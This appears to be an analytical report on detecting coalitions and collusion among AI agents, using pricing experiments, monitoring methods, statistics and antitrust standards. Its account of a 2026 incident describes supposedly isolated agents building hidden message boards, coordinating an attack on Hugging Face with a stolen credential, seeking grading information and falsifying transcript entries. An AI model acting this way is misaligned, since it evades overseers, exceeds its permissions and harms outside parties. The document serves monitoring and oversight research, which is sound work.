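An operator can close only the channels it knows about, but it can use a private fact to detect a link through channels it doesn't know about. The operator gives agent 1 a piece of information that no other source contains, then checks whether agent 2 has it. If the operator picked a six-digit order number at random and agent 2 later writes it down, agent 2 had only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The number could have travelled through a third agent or a shared file, so the test shows that a path exists but doesn't identify it.

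Agent 1 may have no reason to pass on an order number, so a fact that matters to the task is a better test. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, the operator could tell agent 1 alone that the supplier is about to raise its prices. Suppose that agent 2 then rejects the supplier in 70% of those runs and 50% of the others. The operator would need about 93 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level.

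The fact might also reach agent 2 without affecting what it does. An operator with access to hidden states could train a probe on runs in which agent 2 was told the fact directly, then apply it to runs in which only agent 1 was told. A positive result would show that the fact reached agent 2. As with signalling and listening, showing that agent 2 used it would require evidence from agent 2's behaviour.

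Replaying recorded messages can show whether two agents influence each other or one only follows the other. Agent 2 receives messages that agent 1 sent in an earlier run, so they look normal, but agent 1 can't react to agent 2. If agent 2 behaves as it does with a live partner, it may only be following agent 1. If their coordination breaks down, it probably depended on the agents reacting to each other.

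However, recorded messages can also fail because they don't fit the new conversation. If agent 2 proposes a price limit of 40 and the recording answers a proposal of 45 from the earlier run, the mismatch may confuse agent 2. The operator can reduce this problem by restarting a saved run from the middle, with the same history up to that point, and replaying only the next message or two.

### Forcing a price cut

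Sellers can influence one another through prices alone, and an experimenter can't remove prices from a market. But the experimenter can force one seller to change its price and track what its rival does.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error how much each price is likely to earn in each situation. In the basic version, two sellers chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous period's prices and exchanged no messages. With mid-range settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to stabilise. Depending on the settings, their final profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

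High profits could mean that the algorithms had colluded, or that they had failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. To find out which, the researchers made one algorithm cut its price. The rival responded by temporarily cutting its own price, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The high profits also depended on the algorithms giving enough weight to future profit. When the weight on the next period's profit, relative to this period's, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from around 85% to 16%.

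In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) found that high prices can arise without any such punishment. In their simulations, a product costs 1 to make and buyers will pay up to 2. They averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared two ways of exploring prices. Some algorithms tried prices at random. Others started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to another.

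Sellers with no memory can't punish a rival for an earlier price cut. Among these, sellers that explored at random nearly always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while sellers with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. Sellers with inflated estimates did so even when they had a memory of one period and gave almost no weight to future profits, which would have made punishment pointless. Random explorers with the same memory charged competitive prices when they gave future profits little weight, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when they gave them enough.

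Patient sellers that explored at random punished forced price cuts, so the researchers call their high prices genuine collusion. Memoryless or short-sighted sellers also charged high prices but did not punish forced cuts, so the researchers call those prices spurious. An observer who saw only a steady high price could not tell which kind it was.

The memoryless sellers are also a clear example of agents that influenced one another during training but not afterwards. While they were learning, each seller's prices affected the other's profits, and therefore what the other learned. Once they have settled, neither can respond to the other's last price.

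A response to a price cut is evidence of coupling but not of collusion, since a competitive seller may also cut its price when a rival undercuts it. To establish collusion, the investigator has to follow prices and profits long enough to see whether the seller that first cut its price lost more than it gained, and whether prices recovered. The 2023 paper also discusses a finding by Epivent and Lambin that the algorithms in the 2020 study punished price rises as well as cuts. It still counts the algorithms' behaviour as genuine collusion, but calls the punishment of price rises puzzling. The sellers may have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices rather than to price cuts in particular.

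Researchers could run the same experiment on the language-model sellers in Anthropic's pricing game. Changing one seller's posted price at random times would show how far the others follow it.

### Removing what two agents share

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they record two brains at once, a method called hyperscanning. Brains exposed to the same events can synchronise without interacting, as when two people watch the same film in separate rooms. In *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality* (2021), Novembre and Iannetti argued that such recordings can't prove a causal link and that researchers should stimulate both brains instead. That would test whether synchrony changes how people behave towards each other. It would not show that one brain had driven the other, because the stimulation is itself a common cause of the activity in both.

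*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025) found shared patterns of neural activity in interacting mice and in artificial agents as they learned to interact. When the researchers disrupted the parts of the agents' networks that contributed to the shared patterns, the agents' social behaviour declined.

For language-model agents, one could find a direction in agent 1's hidden state that varies together with agent 2's state, and remove it. If the direction is a vector u of length 1, the edited state is

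$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

With h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), h · u is 2.6, and removing the component along u leaves the edited state (1.44, −1.08). Removing a random direction of similar variance would show how much damage any edit does. Mohsin and Rahman used a similar control when they erased the direction found by their probe.

If coordination falls only when the operator removes the shared direction, the agents use whatever that direction encodes, which may be the trade report. In that case, removing it from two purchasing agents that have never had contact would make both stop following the report, and so stop agreeing. To test for a link between the agents, the operator has to edit agent 1 alone and look for a change in agent 2.

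### Where interventions fail

Forcing an agent to take an unusual action can create coupling that would not otherwise occur. If agent 1 suddenly buys from a supplier that has just gone bankrupt, agent 2 may ask what is going on. The agents are then coupled, but this doesn't show that agent 1's ordinary purchases affect agent 2. The operator should therefore choose among actions that agent 1 sometimes takes anyway. The influence formula takes a similar approach, weighting each alternative action by its probability.

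Agents with several channels may switch to another when one closes. Anthropic's sellers still matched prices after they lost every direct channel. Testing every combination of five channels, each open or closed, takes 32 conditions. Researchers can usually use fewer conditions by first giving one agent a private fact, which can reveal a link by any route, and then leaving only one channel open at a time to see which are sufficient.

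Interventions on running agents also can't detect a convention that the agents learned in training. Lowe and colleagues note that agents may get as much reward through a learned convention as through communication. If eight purchasing agents all learned to reject a supplier after its second late delivery, changing one agent's messages or decisions won't affect the others. The negative result is correct, since the agents are not coupled while they run, but their joint behaviour may still need attention. Pairing one of them with an agent trained separately would show how much their joint behaviour depends on the convention.

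Many events can't be rerun, and language models add randomness to those that can. Suppose agent 2 rejected a supplier after a message from agent 1. When the operator repeats the decision, agent 2 rejects the supplier in 90% of reruns with the message and 60% without it. Of every 90 rejections with the message, at least 30 would not have happened without it, because agent 2 rejects the supplier in only 60 of every 100 reruns without the message. At most 40 would not have happened, because agent 2 buys in only 40 of those 100 reruns. The chance that the original rejection depended on the message is therefore between 33% and 44%. More reruns would make the 90% and 60% figures more precise, but they could not narrow that range to a single answer.

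Even rerunning agent 2 requires a copy of everything that was in its context and the same version of the model. In a live market, the rivals and their prices will also have changed, so the operator would have to simulate them. The reruns would then show how agent 2 responds to simulated rivals, which may differ from how it responded to the real ones.

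## Records of deployed systems and the role of monitoring

An investigator who cannot rerun an event has to work from records made at the time. The conclusions those records support depend on what the operator logged, so the operator has to decide in advance what to monitor and why.

### What monitoring is for

Tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes populations of agents that acquire capabilities or goals no single member has. It cites a warning by Tomašev and colleagues that specialised agents could become dangerous together even if none crosses a danger threshold alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds the concern that AI systems meant to check one another may collude unnoticed.

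A monitor for coalitions should detect groups that nobody planned, track which agents join or leave them, and show investigators where to look first. Berg and colleagues propose their spectral method for this kind of screening, not for detecting intent.

Many coalitions are teams that somebody designed. OpenAI keeps its agents isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, but in some runs it lets them delegate work and communicate. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both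 sets, so the team found many that the separate agents missed.

A monitor that flagged every coupled group would constantly raise alarms about teams like this one. A useful monitor therefore needs a list of the groups that people set up on purpose, and should report departures from it, such as a new member or unexpected contact between two teams.

Coupled agents may also be opponents. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They soon began sabotaging one another's work. Each agent's moves depended on what its rivals had just done, so a measure of coupling could group the three together even while they were fighting. With the Mythos 5 model, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. The operator would have to read the agents' messages or examine their actions to tell whether a coupled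 group was fighting or at peace.

### What a monitor can see, and what it costs

| Record | Who usually has it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as prices, orders and edits | The operator and trading partners, sometimes regulators or the public | Establishing how alike unlinked agents would be |
| Messages and written reasoning | The operator or the model's provider; outsiders by invitation | Reading and interpreting them |
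| Hidden states | Whoever hosts the model | Recording enough of them for each agent |

Records of agents' actions are the easiest to collect and are sometimes very informative. Anthropic measured how much of each file in a shared code project came from agents other than the one under study. With two of its models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent kept mostly to its own files. The agents shared a workspace but hardly worked together, which a list of who had access to the project would not have shown.

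Messages contain more information but take longer to read. An independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days to cover roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

When a model is closed, only its provider can record its hidden states. A firm that rents the model over the internet can log what its purchasing agent writes and buys, but not what the model computes. If eight firms rent from one provider, only that provider could compare the hidden states of all eight agents, and it would probably need the firms' permission.

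Storage is manageable if the provider records hidden states only at selected points. A hidden state of 5,120 numbers takes about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Recording one state for each of 70,000 messages would take 0.7 gigabytes. Recording one for every token in 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would take about 27 terabytes for a single layer.

Repeated samples of the same agents are harder to obtain. Berg and colleagues used 150 to 200 recordings, but a deployed agent may do one job and stop. Its only repeated samples are then successive moments of that job, which are a poor substitute because each resembles the last. The investigator also has to match moments between agents. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from occasions when an agent happened to see a clock. Large groups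 also require many comparisons, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Trained probes need only one message, but they don't measure links between agents.

An operator can't count on recovering hidden states later. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, so the outside investigators couldn't run it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

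### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

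Much of the agents' similarity had common causes. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all working on the same benchmark, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on such tasks might all have looked for a way to cheat even if they had never communicated.

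Training was another shared cause. OpenAI found that some of its models had learned to use improvised channels because training rewarded it. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, but agents had set up at least two new ones by the end of July 8. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other, which had been active for about five hours. The repeated appearance of message boards is therefore weak evidence that one group of agents inspired the next.

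Even the choice of target may have had a common cause. In May, an agent on a different training task had searched Hugging Face with someone's exposed credential because it reasoned that its task might have come from there. A few agents might have tried something similar in July even if there had been no board.

### Which evidence showed coordination

The messages are the most direct evidence that the agents were coupled. Almost 25,000 of them named a recipient, and replies answered particular questions. One agent asked another for attack code it believed the other had. The second answered that its code was for a different program and offered to review the first agent's work instead. Two agents that merely had the same task would have no reason to produce that exchange.

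Messages can still be informative without affecting anyone, but the transcripts also contain the agents' reasoning, which can show whether a message had an effect. The founder of the board sent its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more time left. After reading them, the newer agent reasoned that it didn't need to repeat a check its predecessor had already made, so the message had changed what it planned to do.

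The newer agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. To see how far its influence reached, Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. A random sample is better evidence than a striking conversation, because someone searching 70,000 messages could find an apparent example of almost anything.

Some of the information that passed between agents also resembled the private facts that experimenters plant. OpenAI reports that agents posted a credential taken from Hugging Face's systems and that a separate evaluation run later used it. Nobody could have guessed the credential, but another agent could in principle have taken it independently from the same server.

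Wijk and colleagues could sometimes tell copying from independent invention. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found that the main list had become too long, reasoned that there was no convention of personal mailboxes yet, and created its own. The investigators believe that it hadn't seen the first. Later, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made one for itself. In a list of only mailboxes and times, the second mailbox would look as much like a copy as the last one.

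Timing is also ambiguous evidence of coordination. On July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them posted a breakthrough. The agents had started at different times and had different tasks, so their sudden shift suggests that they were responding to the board. But at about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. None of them had discussed stopping on the board, and the investigators think that an outside process shut them down. On a chart of activity, the effect of that common cause would look at least as coordinated as the attack.

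The agents' reasons for joining suggest that common causes and coupling both contributed. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how their tasks would be scored, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. A shared aim probably made the agents willing to join, and they learned from the board that there was something to join.

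### What the records leave uncertain

An investigator with only the first set of transcripts that the team received might have mistaken a large group of agents for a small one. Using that set, the investigators could identify the sender of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. Using the final set, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to an agent.

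The analysis relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how coordinated the others were. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, although the cases found were small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

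Nobody carried out a controlled intervention. When OpenAI responded on July 20, it disabled the storage that the board depended on, but it also stopped the evaluations, so nobody could observe what the agents would have done without the board. The records leave little doubt that the agents were coupled, but they provide much less evidence about how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had been alone.

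### Monitoring in practice

OpenAI had some warning. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led responders to another board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. The company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

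Counting the participants could have made the danger clearer. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents that were supposed to be isolated had posted 1,188 messages. An alarm could have detected many agents writing to one unapproved place without using their hidden states or a theory of their motives, but somebody would have had to decide beforehand that such a group was a reason to stop.

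After the incident, OpenAI used AI to search the recorded reasoning from past training runs for unauthorised communication. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI plans to use this kind of monitoring more. Its search and the METR and Redwood investigation, both of which relied on text, are the clearest 2026 examples of looking for unplanned groups in records from a real system.

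A monitor that checks one agent at a time might also have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI already offers customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on runs from the incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This kind of review requires no evidence that the agent belongs to a coalition. It would be less useful against a group that divided a harmful job into steps that each looked harmless.

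### What outsiders can infer from prices

Regulators usually have much less evidence than OpenAI had. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of pricing software in a real market, examined petrol stations in Germany, where the software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report their price changes to the authorities, but the study had no messages or reasoning to examine and no list of which stations used the software.

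The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. A station's decision to adopt might depend on local conditions that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, they predicted each station's adoption from adoption elsewhere in the same brand, since a decision made at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions in one neighbourhood.

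After adopting the software, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% on average, while stations without any did not raise theirs. The most informative comparison was among places with exactly two stations. Margins there did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, which would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into just over 10.

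A station's gain depended on whether its rival also used the software, which suggests that the two stations' pricing rules interacted. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, lone adopters and stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which the researchers take as a sign that the algorithms had learned tacitly collusive strategies.

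The prices don't show how this happened. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, as some did in laboratory experiments, or they may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Two stations might also have used the same supplier, whose software gave both the same advice. The first stage of the argument is also less surprising because the researchers counted a faster response to rivals as a sign of adoption, so the stations they picked out were likely to be coupled through prices already. That coupling is a concern for customers because margins rose.

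### What monitoring for coupling misses

A monitor can miss real links between agents if they use a channel it doesn't cover. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged files through outside services, so a complete copy of the main board would not include those exchanges.

Other groups act in coordination without any link between their agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a single party carrying out a coordinated strategy through many seemingly independent identities. If each agent follows a script that its owner wrote beforehand, the script is a common cause of their behaviour, and the agents don't need to communicate. Records of who pays for the accounts would then be more useful than any measure of coupling.

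Tacit coordination is the most important gap in monitoring, because agents that only predict one another have no link to detect, even with full access to their hidden states. To catch it, operators and regulators must also watch outcomes, such as profit margins or the number of customers a supplier loses in a week, and investigate sudden changes even when there is no sign of a link.

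## What a credible coalition claim requires

The evidence offered that some agents have formed a coalition ranges from a run of matching decisions to a written plan. Reports of coalitions make one or more of the five claims in the table, and each claim generally needs stronger evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Cheapest alternative explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
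| Likeness: the agents act alike | Matching outputs, counted over every occasion and not only the striking ones | The choice was obvious, and isolated agents would make it too |
| Dependence: their behaviour or hidden states are statistically dependent | A measure of dependence above its shuffled baseline | Chance, or bias from too few recordings |
| Unexplained dependence: known common causes do not account for it | Dependence that remains when the analysis holds every logged input fixed | A shared prompt, document or signal that nobody logged |
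| Influence: changing one agent changes another | Random changes to one agent, followed by changes in the other | The test itself provoked contact that would not otherwise have occurred |
| Unapproved aim: the group pursues an end its operator did not approve | A stated objective, joint actions that depart from it, and a record of what the group wanted instead | A mistake, a vague instruction, or a team that somebody set up on purpose |

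Differences in simple features such as message length are easy to check for, and they sometimes explain most of a result. Mohsin and Rahman fitted a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, without using the text of the messages or the agents' hidden states. Against agents that had been instructed to collude and refused, the same classifier scored 0.542, close to chance, so those agents provide a much fairer test of a detector.

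One of these claims can be true when another is false. Agents that always do the opposite of each other are dependent but not alike, and three agents with the same planted instruction can share an unapproved aim without influencing one another.

### The purchasing agents, claim by claim

Suppose one operator hosts all eight purchasing agents, and each agent decides once a day whether to order from the supplier. The operator examines 200 days of decisions. The results in this example are invented.

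Any two of agents 1, 2 and 3 made the same decision on 84% of days, and every other pair did so on 68%. Each agent ordered on half the days, so two agents deciding at random would have agreed on 50%. All eight agents therefore act alike, and agents 1, 2 and 3 act the most alike.

The mutual information is 0.37 bits between any two of those three and 0.10 bits for every other pair. The operator shuffles the days 999 times for each pair, and no shuffled record reaches the observed value. This establishes dependence between all eight agents.

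The trade report explains much of the agreement. Each agent follows the report on 80% of days, and two agents that did so independently would agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). When the operator sorts the days by the report's content, most pairs show no dependence above the shuffled baseline, but 0.15 bits of dependence remain between any two of agents 1, 2 and 3. Isolated copies of those three, replayed with every logged input, agree on only 68% of days. Nothing in the log accounts for the extra agreement, though an unlogged newsletter that reached only those three agents could.

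For the next 100 days, a coin toss decides whether agent 1 must order from the supplier or reject it. Agent 2 rejects the supplier on 34 of the 50 days when agent 1 must reject it, and on 17 of the 50 when agent 1 must order. A gap that wide would arise by chance in about one in 1,000 such trials. Agent 3 responds in much the same way, but agents 4 to 8 do not respond. Trials that randomise the choices of agent 2 or agent 3 instead show the same pattern. The operator then discovers that the three agents share a file of delivery records. Together with the trial results, this shows that they are a coalition.

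Whether the three agents are also colluding depends on their aim. The operator told every agent to buy from the cheapest supplier that delivers on time. If the file holds only delivery dates, the three are pooling facts to do their job, and the operator may want the other five to join them. If it holds a plan to reject every offer until the supplier gives their firms a secret discount, the group has an aim that nobody approved. Every earlier test could give the same results in both cases.

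*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion between language-model agents, requires the intended objective to be stated explicitly so that an auditor can measure departures from it. The auditor can change the recorded decisions of a suspected subgroup and recompute the outcome without rerunning the whole episode. The operator could replace the three agents' rejections with orders on the days when the supplier was both cheapest and punctual, and might find that their firms overpaid by $6,000. This is easy to calculate if the other agents' decisions are held fixed, but it then leaves out how those agents would have responded. The calculation also doesn't show what the three agents were aiming for. Agents that misread a price list could waste just as much, so the operator still needs the plan in the file.

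### How rarity weakens an alarm

The operator in the example began with eight agents and a reason to suspect them. But when a monitor covers thousands of groups, most will be honest, so even a low false-alarm rate will produce many false alarms.

Suppose a monitor catches 45% of colluding groups and raises an alarm for 1% of honest ones, as the best version of the free-choice probe did. If one group in 1,000 colludes, then among 100,000 groups the monitor would flag 45 of the 100 colluding groups and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 45 of 1,044 alarms, about 4%, would be right. If one group in 100 colludes, 450 of 1,440 alarms, about 31%, would be right.

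A stricter threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more collusion. Mohsin and Rahman report that, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe caught 24% of attempts.

| Share of alarms that are right | One group in 1,000 colludes | One group in 100 colludes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% false alarms | 4% | 31% |
| 24% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 19% | 71% |

The second row is less certain because its 0.1% false-alarm rate amounts to only about four false alarms in 3,894 honest episodes. If the true rate were 0.2%, the 19% would fall to 11%. If false alarms rose from 1% to 4%, as they did when a probe was moved from code review to committees, the 31% would fall to 10% even if recall stayed the same. Operators seldom know how common collusion is, so they should calculate these figures for several plausible rates of collusion before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

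### How many links appear by chance

Testing every pair of agents for a link creates many chances for error. The 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident form 719,400 pairs. If none of them were linked, a test with a 1% error rate per pair would still report about 7,200 links. Each agent would seem to be linked to about 12 others. If the errors were independent, about 290 sets of three agents would also look like small coalitions, because every pair in them would seem linked.

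The operator could demand stronger evidence for each pair. To keep the chance of any false link below 5%, the threshold for each pair would have to be 0.05/719,400, or about 7 in 100 million. A surrogate test needs more than 14 million shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small.

Retesting the flagged pairs on new recordings takes far less computation. At the same error rate, about 72 false links would remain after a second test, and fewer than one on average after a third. However, retesting removes only the links that arose by chance. Two unlinked agents that respond to the same daily report will still be flagged, because their behaviour really is statistically dependent.

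The problem is smaller for the purchasing agents, but it remains. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so testing each pair at the 1% level gives about a 25% chance of finding at least one false link, assuming independent errors.

### Checking again and again

Repeated checks cause the same problem. A monitor that tests new data every week at a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Repeatedly testing a single growing record doesn't solve this because, as Rose and colleagues point out, a test designed for a fixed amount of data will eventually cross its threshold by chance if somebody keeps checking.

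One remedy is to keep a running score that works like a gambler's money. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets every day against the hypothesis that two agents are unlinked, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If eᵢ is the factor by which the bet on day i multiplies the money, the total after t days is

$$M_t=e_1\times e_2\times\cdots\times e_t$$

The odds are fair if, for unlinked agents, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened on earlier days. Statisticians call such a factor an e-value. The simplest e-value, according to *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), is a likelihood ratio. Here that is the probability of the day's result if the agents are linked, divided by its probability if they are not. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

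$$P\left(M_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

To see why, imagine many gamblers who each stop on reaching $1/α. Nobody can expect to gain from a fair game, so their average money is never more than the $1 they started with. Nobody has less than zero, so if a share p of them have reached $1/α, the average is at least p/α dollars. Since that can't exceed $1, p can't exceed α. An operator who raises the alarm when the money reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm for that pair, however often they check.

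In the invented example, the trade report alone predicts that agents 1 and 2 will agree on 68% of days. Suppose the operator bets that they will agree on 84%. Each day of agreement multiplies the operator's money by 0.84/0.68, or about 1.24, and each day of disagreement multiplies it by 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. If the agents are unlinked, the expected factor is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, so the bet is fair. If they agree on 84% of days, a $1 stake typically reaches $100 after about 70 days.

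*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a test that can be checked at any time can be less powerful than one with a schedule of looks fixed in advance. In the example, a single test after 76 days with the same false-alarm limit would detect the link about 77% of the time. The running score would have reached $100 by then in about 65% of cases, but the operator could keep it going.

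The method also works fairly well with many pairs. The operator can keep a separate account for each pair and raise the alarm when the average across all accounts reaches $100. With 28 pairs, a single linked pair's account would have to reach about $2,800 to trigger the alarm on its own, which would take around 120 days instead of 70. With 719,400 pairs, it would take about 270 days. The alarm would show that at least one link exists, and the account with the most money would suggest which pair to examine.

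Rose and colleagues propose sequential tests of this kind for detecting collusion and explain how to turn any test's p-value into a bet. One of their rules multiplies the money by 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and three such results in a row take it past $100. They also warn that the guarantee can fail if the monitor always scores whichever group looks most suspicious.

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false positive due to chance, but not one due to a common cause. If two unlinked agents both read an unlogged newsletter that raised their agreement to 80%, their account would reach $100 after about 150 days.

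### What courts ask for beyond parallel conduct

Courts applying competition law have long had to distinguish rivals that have agreed to act alike from rivals that act alike without an agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) concerned four telephone companies that allegedly controlled at least 90% of local service in the 48 contiguous states. Customers accused them of secretly agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. But a lower court had found that each company's own interests fully explained why it resisted newcomers.

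The Court ruled that the complaint did not justify a lawsuit. A court may infer an agreement from parallel conduct, but such conduct doesn't prove one, because firms facing the same market conditions often make the same choice independently. A complaint therefore needs further facts that suggest an agreement. Both sides accepted, for example, that it would be enough if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the same time, for no other discernible reason.

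This is only the standard for starting a case. To win at a later stage, the customers would have needed evidence that tended to exclude independent action. In *Starr v. Sony BMG*, the Second Circuit (2010) let a case continue under the initial standard because the complaint contained enough facts to suggest an agreement.

Lawyers call these further facts plus factors. Examples include acts that would harm a firm unless its rivals did the same, regular opportunities to communicate, and contrived business reasons for suspicious conduct. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, propose ranking them by strength. If F is the factor and C is the existence of a cartel, the strength S and the resulting probability of a cartel are

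$$S=\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid \text{not } C)},\qquad P(C\mid F)=\frac{1}{1+O/S}$$

where O is the odds against a cartel before anyone considers the factor. To illustrate, they assume a 25% initial chance of a cartel, so O is 3. Suppose 15% of cartels tell their sales staff to put price before volume, but only 0.1% of competitive firms do. The factor's strength is 150, and it raises the probability to 98%. Stable market shares, which they suppose occur in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, have a strength of only 3.3 and raise it to 53%. By the same measure, a probe with 45% recall and 1% false alarms has a strength of 45. That would be impressive against odds of 3 to 1, but against 999 to 1 it gives the 4% calculated earlier.

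How strongly a factor suggests coordination depends on the setting. Machines that make the outer layer of cardboard run at one speed around the clock, so stable production shares are normal in that industry and are weak evidence of collusion. Likewise, identical file names are weak evidence of a link between agents that run on the same model. One of the strongest factors Kovacic and colleagues list is a firm knowing sales or inventory figures that a rival had no reason of its own to reveal. A similar sign in agents is a private fact that an operator plants in one agent and later finds in another.

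Kovacic and colleagues also want courts to weigh plus factors together, and *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) criticises federal courts for examining such evidence one piece at a time. Starting from even odds, one factor of strength 4 raises the probability of a cartel to 80%, and two independent ones raise it to 94%. An investigator of AI agents should combine evidence too, but only after checking that the pieces are independent. If matching decisions and matching hidden states both come from one trade report, treating them as separate evidence would count the same report twice.

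Antitrust law is less useful as a guide to where an operator should draw the line. When rivals merely watch and respond to each other's prices, American courts don't treat that as an agreement, even though the rivals are influencing each other. An operator doesn't need to prove an agreement before it restricts its own agents, and it can often run experiments on them that a court could never run on firms.

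### Precaution and accusation

An operator that insisted on all this evidence might act too late. A running score that needed 70 days would have been useless in the Hugging Face incident, where agents joined the attack in large numbers after a single post. An operator can reasonably take a precaution on weaker evidence than it would need for an accusation, because a mistaken precaution usually does less harm.

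Kovacic and colleagues give a rule that makes this precise. Let p be the probability of collusion, h₁ the harm of acting against innocent parties and h₂ the harm of failing to act against guilty ones. Acting causes less expected harm when (1 − p)h₁ < p·h₂, or

$$p>\frac{1}{1+h_2/h_1}$$

They assume a threshold of 90% for a criminal conviction, which treats convicting the innocent as nine times as harmful as acquitting the guilty. They also suggest that courts could require less proof when a public agency seeks only an order about future conduct. Pausing a few agents may require much less. If an unnecessary pause costs $200 and a missed conspiracy costs $20,000, a pause is justified when the probability of a conspiracy is above 1/101, or about 1%. An alarm with a 4% chance of being right would justify a pause, even though about 96 of every 100 such pauses would be unnecessary.

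This argument assumes that the precaution is effective and causes little disruption. Closing a channel can do damage if agents need it to share a limited system, and it does nothing about a harmful prompt that they all received. Stopping the agents can also destroy evidence, so an operator should first save the logs, the agents' memory and the exact version of the model.

Likeness alone can justify limits on outcomes, such as requiring human approval when more than four of the eight purchasing agents drop a supplier in one week. That protects the supplier whether the agents conferred or merely read the same page. Dependence is a good reason to keep fuller records and replay the agents in isolation. If known common causes don't explain the dependence, it is reasonable to pause the agents briefly and run a controlled test, but the operator should say only that it suspects a link.

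Once a test shows influence, the operator can control the channel that carries it. If the influence is stronger inside the group than outside, the operator can also call the group a coalition. Accusing the agents of collusion, and permanently shutting them down or reporting them to a regulator on that basis, also requires evidence of an unapproved aim and of harm to others or to the operator. A dangerous goal may be reason enough to shut down an agent, whether or not it belongs to a coalition.
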